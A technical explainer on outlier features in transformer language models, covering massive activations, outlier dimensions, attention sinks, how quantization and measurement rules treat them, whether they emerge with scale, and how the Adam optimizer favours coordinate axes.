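# Outlier features in transformer residual streams and their role in storing and retrieving information

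## What are outlier features in a transformer?

Outlier features are the few entries in a transformer's internal vectors that, after training, hold values tens or even thousands of times the typical size. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, keeps a vector for each piece of text, which is a list of numbers often thousands long. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of about 2,000 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, where the median was about 0.2.

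Engineers mostly know these values as a nuisance. They round a model's numbers to 8 or 4 bits so that it needs less memory, and Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) explain in *LLM.int8()* that a single huge number reduces the precision of all the others that share its scale. Researchers who study the inside of models are interested in these values because deleting a few of them can wreck a model, which suggests that they serve some function. One proposal is that they help the model store and retrieve information.

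### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in an embedding table. BERT-base, an early transformer from Google, has $d = 768$. Each entry in the vector is a channel, also called a "dimension" or "coordinate".

After the lookup, the model works by adding. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for models of the Llama type as

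$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is what the block computes. (An attention block also reads the vectors of earlier tokens.) The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that the blocks have written so far. This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Nothing in a running sum fades by itself. If a block writes 2,000 into a channel, roughly 2,000 stays there until another block writes roughly −2,000.

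RMSNorm is the rescaling that happens before a block reads the stream. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all $d$ entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}.$$

The gain $\gamma_j$ is a learned number, one per channel. If all the gains are 1, the result has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the length of the input. With these gains, RMSNorm leaves the four-channel vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The large channel shrinks the others by a factor of fifty in the copy that the block reads, although the stream still holds the original numbers. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the channels before it rescales, and BERT applies it after each block instead of before.

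Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains many heads, and each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $t$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$. Softmax then turns these scores into weights:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}.$$

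The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, which an output matrix maps back into the stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, and values determine what it copies. Because the weights are all positive and sum to one, a head can't give every token a weight of zero, even when no token holds anything useful for it.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. In Llama models it computes

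$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $x$ is the normalised vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The intermediate vector is usually three or four times as long as $x$. After the last block, one more RMSNorm and one more matrix turn the stream into scores for the next token.

### Why no channel should be special

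Transformer blocks read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, which can mix the channels in any way. These operations therefore don't require information to be in a particular channel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) conclude in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in theory the stream's individual coordinates should have no special meaning.

The argument is short enough to give in full. Take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, that is, a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which changes directions but preserves lengths and angles. Now rotate the whole stream, so that $Qh$ stands wherever $h$ stood:

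1. Multiply the embeddings, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by $Q$ on the left.
2. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $WQ^\top$.
3. Since $Qh$ is as long as $h$, RMSNorm without gains gives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$.
4. Each reader then computes $WQ^\top Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$, exactly what it computed before.

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated so that each channel holds a mixture of the old channels, without changing the model's outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues proved this in *SliceGPT* (2024) and built a compression method on it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same fact to remove outliers by rotation before rounding the model's values to 4 bits.

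Two details can break the equality, but both can be fixed. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that unequal gains do not commute with a rotation, so one first has to multiply the gains into the matrices that follow. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert the model to RMSNorm by moving this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

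Elhage and colleagues also tested the argument on a real network. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all channels, then applied a random rotation to its weights. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, and rounding error raised it by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

If the axes are arbitrary, whatever a model represents should point in a random direction relative to them and spread over all channels, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. The 200-million-parameter model has 1,280 channels, so a vector of length 100 should put something like 2.8 into each. Instead, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 channels with extreme values. A set of axes that a model treats differently from arbitrary directions is a privileged basis, and the residual stream evidently has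 one. (The main suspect, provisionally, is Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.)

Under the rotation argument, the residual stream can contain very large vectors, but there is no reason for their size to be concentrated in one coordinate. Why a model needs a large vector and why that vector lies along a coordinate axis are separate questions, and their answers may well be unrelated. The argument applies only to the stream itself. Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and Ferrando and colleagues note that this gives the entries there a privileged basis.

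### Four things with similar names

An outlier feature is a channel of the hidden vector with unusually large values, whether or not those values mean anything. This follows Dettmers and colleagues, who use "feature" for one channel of that vector. Many interpretability papers, including one by Ferrando and colleagues, instead use the word for a property of the input that a human could recognise, such as "this text is in French".

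The table shows an imaginary stream with five tokens and five channels. The numbers are invented, though the proportions are realistic.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | **11.8** | −0.2 | **1,900** | 0.1 |
| cat | −0.4 | **12.5** | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| slept | 0.1 | **12.1** | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| . | 0.2 | **11.6** | 0.3 | **1,850** | −0.2 |
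| It | −0.1 | **12.3** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Channel 2 is an **outlier dimension**, a fixed channel that is large on most tokens. BERT-base has two, channels 308 and 381. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (*BERT Busters*, 2021) ran Wikipedia text through the model and found that up to 95% of the tokens had abnormally large values at the channels they had identified. Newer models have outlier dimensions too. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ordinary softmax attention and found one dominant channel, which was about the same size on every token and in every layer.

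The two big numbers in channel 4 are **massive activations**, which are extreme values in single cells of the table, found in a few fixed channels and on only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. For a short sentence, the stream holds roughly 40,000 numbers at one layer, and at most four of them are massive activations. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and keep almost the same value until layer 30. Which tokens have them depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token does, while in Mixtral-8x7B words like "and" and "of" can too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* calls the affected tokens spike tokens and adds that the affected channels rise together, in almost fixed ratios to one another.

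An **attention sink** is a token that receives a large share of the attention weight from many other tokens, whatever its meaning. It doesn't appear in this table because it is a pattern in the attention weights, which would need a table of tokens by tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that the token's meaning matters little. When Llama-2-13B could see only a sliding window of the 1,024 most recent tokens of a book, its perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens of the text in view brought perplexity down to 5.40, and replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

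**Large values in queries and keys** are the fourth phenomenon. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the vectors that attention heads compute from the residual stream. Certain coordinates of the queries and keys were several times larger than the average in their head, and they fell at similar positions in different heads, although each head computes its vectors separately. The pattern did not appear in the value vectors, or in GPT-2 and OPT, two older models that lack rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position. These "massive values" are distinct from "massive activations", which occur in the residual stream itself, and the two may have different causes.

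Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in different channels or in the same one. In 2024, Sun and colleagues applied the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues to two Llama models and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a channel with massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an overlap in Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from Alibaba, where channel 1423 is large on most tokens and also exceeds 1,000 on the first one. That channel is both an outlier dimension and a site of massive activations, so the two terms are better read as descriptions of a pattern than as mutually exclusive labels.

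Qiu and colleagues also have the best evidence that one of these patterns can occur without the others. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a learned sink built into its attention, separate from the text. Its real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations, but it still has outlier dimensions, which Qiu and colleagues call "residual sinks". Outlier dimensions therefore do not exist merely to support attention sinks on the first token.

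### From BERT to massive activations

The four names come from groups that encountered the phenomena for different reasons. In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues were studying how much of a BERT-type model they could delete, and found that the same few channels stood out in layer after layer and that the models depended on them. They traced these channels to unusually large weights in LayerNorm and saw a similar effect in GPT-2. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues, who were working on compression, found at most seven such channels in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. These channels were large on most tokens and, in the bigger models, affected every layer. In March 2023 Elhage and colleagues followed up on those results by asking why the outliers lie on coordinate axes. That September Xiao and colleagues, who wanted models to handle endless streams of text, introduced the term "attention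 sinks". In February 2024 Sun and colleagues introduced the term "massive activations", argued that these were not the channels Dettmers and colleagues had described, and connected them with attention sinks.

An outlier's large size does not show whether it helps a model store and retrieve information. The outlier might carry content, in which case its value should change with the text and later layers should use the change. It might be a constant, the same for every input, like the $b$ in $Wx + b$. Or it might be a marker, present on some tokens and absent from others, so that a later head can find the tokens that have it. These possibilities can overlap. If a massive activation is always about 1,900 when it occurs, its exact value carries almost no content, but a later layer could still use its presence or absence on a token.

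## How are outlier features measured, and do they appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers began to count outliers carefully because a few large values spoiled a simple way of shrinking language models. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, but an 8-bit number can have only 256 different values. In the most common method, as Dettmers and colleagues describe it, an engineer finds the largest magnitude in a set of numbers, multiplies them all by the same scale factor (127 divided by that magnitude), and rounds the results to whole numbers. Dividing by the same factor later approximately recovers the original numbers.

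### How one large value spoils the rounding

For 0.5 and −0.3 alone, the factor is 127/0.5 = 254. The computer stores 127 and −76, which turn back into 0.5 and −0.299. If the set also contains 60, the factor drops to 127/60, or about 2.12:

| Original value | Times 127/60 | Stored integer | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −0.3 | −0.64 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 60 | 127 | 127 | 60 |

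The two small values now differ only in sign, and −0.3 is off by more than half. Any value within 0.236 of zero rounds to zero. Ordinary channels in the models that Dettmers and colleagues measured usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5, so when quantized alongside a 60, they would be limited to 15 of the 255 integers from −127 to 127. Alongside a massive activation of 2,000, every value smaller in magnitude than about 7.9 rounds to zero.

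Giving each token its own scale limits the damage from a massive activation to the token where it occurs. It doesn't help with an outlier dimension, because nearly every token has a large value there. A separate scale for each channel would isolate the problem, but each output of the matrix multiplication is a sum over channels, $\sum_k X_{tk}W_{kj}$, and a scale that depends on the channel $k$ can't be moved outside that sum, unlike one that depends only on the token $t$.

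Dettmers and colleagues therefore split the multiplication in two. Channels that contain a value of 6 or more stay in 16 bits, and the remaining 99.9% of the values are multiplied in 8 bits. One of their test models, with 13 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with one shared scale for a whole matrix, and 12.45 with the split method. The method needed a rule for identifying outlier channels.

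### The same distortion in cosine similarity

Outliers also interfere with a standard way of comparing what a model represents. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Each channel adds one term to the sum, and the terms need not be of similar size. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) made this point in *All Bark and No Bite*: one to three channels can dominate the whole score.

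A single large channel can dominate the cosine similarity between two tokens. Suppose each token has 1,000 ordinary channels with values of 1 or −1, and one more channel where both have 60. If the ordinary channels are unrelated, their terms cancel and the similarity is 3,600/4,600, or 0.78. If they are exact opposites, it is still 2,600/4,600, or 0.57. Without the large channel, the similarities would be 0 and −1.

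*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest channel accounted for about 9% of the variance in the hidden vectors on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five for about 19%. These figures can understate the effect of outlier channels on cosine similarity. Variance leaves out each channel's mean but cosine similarity includes it, so a channel that is always at 60 contributes nothing to the variance and a great deal to the cosine. A high cosine similarity between two tokens in the raw residual stream is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them alike, unless someone has first removed or rescaled the outlier channels.

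### Rules for finding outliers

*LLM.int8()* defines a channel as an outlier if its magnitude reaches at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Dettmers and colleagues chose these thresholds empirically. They chose 6.0 because keeping all channels above that value in 16 bits stopped the damage from 8-bit rounding, and they chose the two percentages so that the rule would find a single outlier in their smallest model.

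*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) has a different criterion, which applies to one value on one token. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, restate it as

$$|a|>100 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|a|}{\mathrm{median}(|h_\ell|)}\ge 1000,$$

where $a$ is the value and $h_\ell$ holds the vectors of all tokens at layer $\ell$. It is a loose rule of thumb, and it has no condition on how many tokens are affected.

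The two rules can disagree completely. Here is an invented stream with 20 tokens and five channels, whose values are the same in every layer:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 8 | 1,500 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Each of 2 to 20 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Channel B exceeds 6 on all 20 tokens, so it is an outlier by the *LLM.int8()* rule. Channel C exceeds 6 on only one of the 20 tokens, or 5%, which is below the required 6%. Under the massive-activation criterion, only channel C is an outlier, so two researchers using different criteria could each report one outlier channel in this model and mean different channels. The median magnitude is 0.3, so the 1,500 in channel C is 5,000 times the median and qualifies, while the values in channel B are only about 30 times the median and far below 100.

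The two criteria probably also apply to different vectors. Dettmers and colleagues examined the inputs to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks. In models that normalise before each block, these inputs are rescaled copies of the residual stream. The massive-activation criterion applies to the stream itself, where nothing limits the size of a value.

Kurtosis avoids thresholds and gives a single score for how unevenly the channels share the total size. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take the root mean square $s_j$ of each channel over all tokens and then compute

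$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

The kurtosis score is 1 if all channels are equally large and approaches $d$, the number of channels, if one channel dominates. For the invented stream it is 4.99, close to the maximum of 5, almost entirely because of channel C. Without the first token, which contains the 1,500, the score is still 4.95, now because of channel B. A high kurtosis is good evidence that some channel stands out, but it doesn't distinguish an outlier dimension from a massive activation.

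Papers also use different versions of kurtosis. The ordinary statistic is 3 for a Gaussian. *DartQuant* (2025) subtracts 3, so a Gaussian scores 0, and the version by He and colleagues runs from 1 to $d$. He and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the ratio of the largest channel to the median channel, and find that it agrees closely with their kurtosis.

Another approach is to count a value as an outlier if it lies more than four standard deviations above the mean for its token. This threshold adapts to each model's scale, but the outliers themselves inflate the standard deviation. In the five-channel example, no value can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so even 1,500 would not count as an outlier. In a vector of any width, at most one value in 17 can exceed the threshold.

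Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, use ranks instead. They fed 50,000 passages from Wikipedia to eight open models, took the last-layer vector after each passage, and ranked all the magnitudes. They count a channel as an outlier dimension if its median over the passages falls within the top 1%. The models had between 4 and 38 such channels out of several thousand, with values that averaged at least eight standard deviations above the mean. Most of these channels were not outliers in earlier layers. The same last layer had no massive activations under the criterion they applied.

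The choice of layer therefore matters as much as the choice of rule. Sun and colleagues report that massive activations generally appear only in intermediate layers. In other cases, activation values keep growing more unequal with depth. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that kurtosis in a small fine-tuned model rises from 9 at the embeddings to 73 at layer 4 and 271 at layer 11. The average variance only about doubles over the same stretch, so the values become much more unequal without becoming much larger overall.

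In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues looked for outlier channels in a model's weights, without running any text through it. The matrices that compute queries, keys and values have one column for each channel of the residual stream, and the attention block's output matrix has one row for each. They measured the norm of every such column and row and flagged those more than four standard deviations above the mean for their matrix. They called a channel persistent if it was flagged in three or more layers.

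Their results overlap with the older ones to a surprising degree. BERT-base has 11 persistent channels out of 768, including 308 and 381, the two that Kovaleva and colleagues identified in 2021 by their unusually large LayerNorm weights. LLaMA-2-7B has 54 persistent channels out of 4,096. One of the most prominent, 2533, is also one of the model's two channels with massive activations. The other massive-activation channel, 1415, does not appear in their list of leading channels.

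Still, the length of a column measures how strongly an attention block reads from a channel, not how large the channel's values are. Llama 3 8B has 164 persistent channels by this method, three times as many as Llama 2 7B. But its activations have lower kurtosis: *DartQuant* reports 44 for Llama 3 8B and 88 for Llama 2 7B.

The activation measures all depend on the coordinate axes, which can be checked by rotating the axes and measuring again. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) does this for several open models. It uses kurtosis, scaled so that a Gaussian scores 0, and the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude divided by the root mean square. The vectors that enter the query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B have an average crest factor of 12.0 and a kurtosis of 24.4. Rotation removes only the concentration on a few axes, and the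 figures fall to 3.7 and −0.02, as would be expected from a few thousand independent Gaussian numbers.

The largest numbers in that comparison come from inside the feed-forward block, where Qwen3-4B has a crest factor of 33 and a kurtosis of 459 at the input to the block's last matrix. Engineers have to deal with these outliers too, but they are in the block's intermediate vector, not the residual stream. A figure for "activation outliers" in a paper on compression may refer to either.

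### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues applied their rule to ten models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The table lists them by perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
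|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
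| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

Outlier features seem to increase suddenly when models are compared by number of parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rises from 62% to 100%, the share of affected tokens rises from 28% to 75%, and the outliers more than double in size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. Ordinary 8-bit methods begin to fail at about this model size, and Dettmers and colleagues called the change a phase shift.

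In the same paper, Dettmers and colleagues plot the share of affected layers against perplexity instead of model size. They describe a smooth exponential rise and conclude that there is "nothing sudden about emergence". On this view, better models have more outliers, and size matters only because larger models are usually better.

The evidence for a sudden jump is thin. The model just below the jump is GPT-J and the one just above it is a fairseq model, so the two being compared were built by different teams. Within the fairseq family, the share of affected layers rises from 25% to 64%, falls to 52%, then rises to 100% as the models grow. No fairseq model has between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so these figures don't show whether the last rise is abrupt.

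The smooth interpretation also has a weakness, because the jump from 62% to 100% occurs between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which are within half a point of each other in perplexity. A steep exponential could fit both, but ten models are few for establishing the shape of a curve. The number of outlier channels is better evidence for gradual growth, since it rises from one to seven and never falls as perplexity improves.

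### Large models without outlier dimensions

To test directly whether size matters, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere kept the architecture fixed and varied the training (*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, 2023). They trained a series of 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, for up to 75,000 steps each, changing one or two settings at a time. These settings included weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and the choice between two 16-bit number formats, fp16 and bf16. The bf16 format covers a wider range than fp16.

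None of the 6-billion-parameter variants had any outlier dimensions under the *LLM.int8()* rule. Neither did the models that Ahmadian and colleagues trained to completion, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

The variants still differed in how well they coped with 8-bit rounding. With a weight decay of 0.1, average performance on eight tasks fell by 0.09%, and with 0.001 it fell by 1.36%. The worst result among the variants with normal accuracy was 1.73%, for fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01. With the best combination of settings, rounding cost the 52-billion-parameter model nothing on average (77.31 before, 77.39 after), while OPT-66B from Meta, the closest in size, had lost around 42% on a similar set of tasks. Whatever broke the OPT models was therefore not an inevitable result of size. (Why these settings matter is a question about how training works, and the next section takes it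 up.)

The zero is less clear-cut than it sounds, as Ahmadian and colleagues found when they tried other rules. Following the logic of the original paper, they lowered the threshold from 6.0 to 4.2, the value at which their smallest model had exactly one outlier dimension. Most variants still had none, but the one with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01 had six. Then they tried a cut-off of four standard deviations:

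| Model | Magnitude of at least 6.0 | Magnitude above 4.2 | Above 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, fully trained | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| 6B, fully trained | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same 410-million-parameter model has zero, one, or 55 outlier dimensions, depending on how they are counted. None of these counts clearly tracked the damage from rounding, and Ahmadian and colleagues stopped using outlier counts to predict it. They had more success with continuous measures such as the rounding error, which at the attention input of a typical block was 6.9 times as large in an fp16 variant as in its bf16 counterpart.

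The finding of "no outliers" in the Cohere models leaves open whether they had massive activations. These rules for identifying outliers all require a channel to be large on at least 6% of tokens, so a massive activation on only the first token of a long text would not count.

### Growth with size and growth with training

Small models have outliers too. The smallest GPT-2 in the table above has one by the *LLM.int8()* rule, but partly because Dettmers and colleagues set the rule so that it would. The fairseq model with 125 million parameters is stronger evidence. Its most common outlier has a median value of −23, larger in magnitude than that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Rounding with one shared scale raised its perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76, the largest proportional increase among the five fairseq models. Using finer scales reduced the perplexity to 35.84, and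 also keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits reduced it to 25.83.

Massive activations also appear in small models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 and 290 million parameters that develop the usual pattern, an extreme value in a fixed channel on the first token. He et al. saw kurtosis become large in models of about 130 million parameters, whichever common type of normalisation they used.

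The best evidence on size comes from Pythia, EleutherAI's suite of models with published intermediate checkpoints. The models share the same basic architecture, so comparing them avoids the mixing of model families that weakens the 2022 result. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues ran ten passages of text through nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and divided the largest value in each layer by the median. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The ratio rises steeply up to about 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again, modestly, above 6 billion. It grows 28-fold from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and by about a third from there to 12 billion.

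No activation in Pythia-14M meets the criterion for a massive activation. The largest values are below 100, and their ratio of 83 is far below the required 1,000. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues point out that these values behave like massive activations in every other respect: they stay in particular channels, persist across inputs and are much larger than the model's other activations. The researchers therefore dropped the thresholds and tracked the largest value in each layer.

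The claim that outliers "emerge with scale" can mean different things. If it means that small models have no outliers, it is wrong. If it means that in some families the larger models have outliers in more layers and on more tokens, it fairly describes the models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, but the Cohere models are an exception. Sometimes it means only that a quantity that grows with model size has passed a chosen threshold. In Pythia, for example, the ratio must pass 1,000 somewhere between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the model need not change abruptly at that point.

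A fixed threshold can produce part of the trend. After RMSNorm with gains of 1, a channel that holds 1% of a vector's squared length has the value $\sqrt{0.01\,d}$, which is 2.8 in a model with 768 channels and 6.4 in a model with 4,096. A threshold between these values would count the channel as an outlier only in the wider model, even though its share of the vector is the same in both. This effect can't explain a jump between two models of nearly the same size, but it is a reason to prefer relative measures when models differ in width.

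Among more recent open models, size alone predicts little about outliers. *DartQuant* reports a kurtosis of 88 for Llama 2 7B, 59 for 13B and 245 for 70B. Macocco and colleagues found 4 outlier dimensions in the last layer of OPT-13B and 38 in that of a 14B Qwen model. Architecture also matters. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared six architectures and reports that average kurtosis was two to three times lower in models with linear attention, which omits the softmax, than in ordinary transformers such as Qwen2.5.

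Newer model families also differ in several ways, such as their normalisation and whether they route tokens to different sub-networks, so a trend across them can't be attributed to size alone. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites these differences as the motivation for its survey of 24 checkpoints from eight families, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and argues that no earlier study had measured these families under a single protocol.

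Time in training may matter as much as size. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found no massive activations in any Pythia model before training, and followed their growth through the checkpoints. In the middle layers the ratio of largest to median value climbs roughly like a logarithm until training ends at step 143,000. In the first and last few layers it peaks early, within about 60,000 steps, and then declines. One formula fits both patterns:

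$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t)+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step. If $\lambda$ is zero, the curve rises without a peak, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it turn over. The average fit over 188 layers is very good ($R^2 = 0.984$), so the growth is regular and contains no sudden onset that the curve would miss. With five free parameters for each layer, though, a good fit to a smooth series says little about the cause, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave the reason for this shape open.

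The ratio alone can also be misleading, because it can rise while the massive activation shrinks, as long as the median shrinks faster. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked the token's largest channel, median and root mean square separately and found periods when this happened.

McClendon and colleagues also measure what they call isolation. They sort the channels of the token with the massive activation by magnitude, divide each value by the next one down, and take the largest of these ratios. An isolation near 1 means the magnitudes decline gradually from the massive activation, while a high isolation means a few channels stand apart from the rest. In Pythia-410m, the ratio of the largest magnitude to the median had mostly settled by step 10,000, but isolation started near 1 and was still increasing when training ended, at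 about 17. A model can therefore have very large values long before it has a distinct group of outliers.

This complicates comparisons across sizes, since a small model may lack a separate group of outliers only because its training was short. McClendon and colleagues say this may be true of their own models, the smallest of which has 51 million parameters. After 10,000 to 40,000 training steps, the magnitudes in those models still formed a continuous slope.

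Which channels become outliers is settled early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that end up largest have been the top three since about step 4,000. The specific channels seem to be a matter of chance. EleutherAI trained the same model with different random seeds, and the largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard run; 110, 345 and 27 in another; and 424, 584 and 216 in a third.

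## Why does training put large values on particular coordinates?

An explanation of outlier features has to cover why some direction grows so large and why that direction is a coordinate axis. Researchers know more about the second question, and most of the evidence points to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Adam is hard to avoid when training large language models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models on a public index. Every developer on the list who disclosed a training algorithm had used a variant of Adam or of Muon, a newer method. The Muon variants also use AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, for some parameters.

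### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

At each training step, a computer works out how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. These rates form the gradient $g$. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every single weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

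$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction that matters early in training because the averages start at zero. The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, usually $10^{-8}$. Because of the division, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

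Take two weights with gradient (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.1. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so Adam moves each weight by 0.1 whatever the size of its gradient. Now rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, which becomes (5, 0). Compute the step there and rotate it back:

| Method | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes, rotated back |
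|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.4, −0.3) | (−0.4, −0.3) |
| Adam | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.08, −0.06) |

Rotating the coordinate axes changes the direction of Adam's step but not that of gradient descent, even though the underlying problem is the same. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring in Adam's $v_t$, since squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Only reordering the axes or flipping their signs leaves Adam's path unchanged.

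In real transformers, the choice of coordinates has a large effect on training with Adam. Applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys leaves every attention score unchanged, so Singh used such rotations to make two copies of a model that computed the same function with different weights. The copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrix products that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

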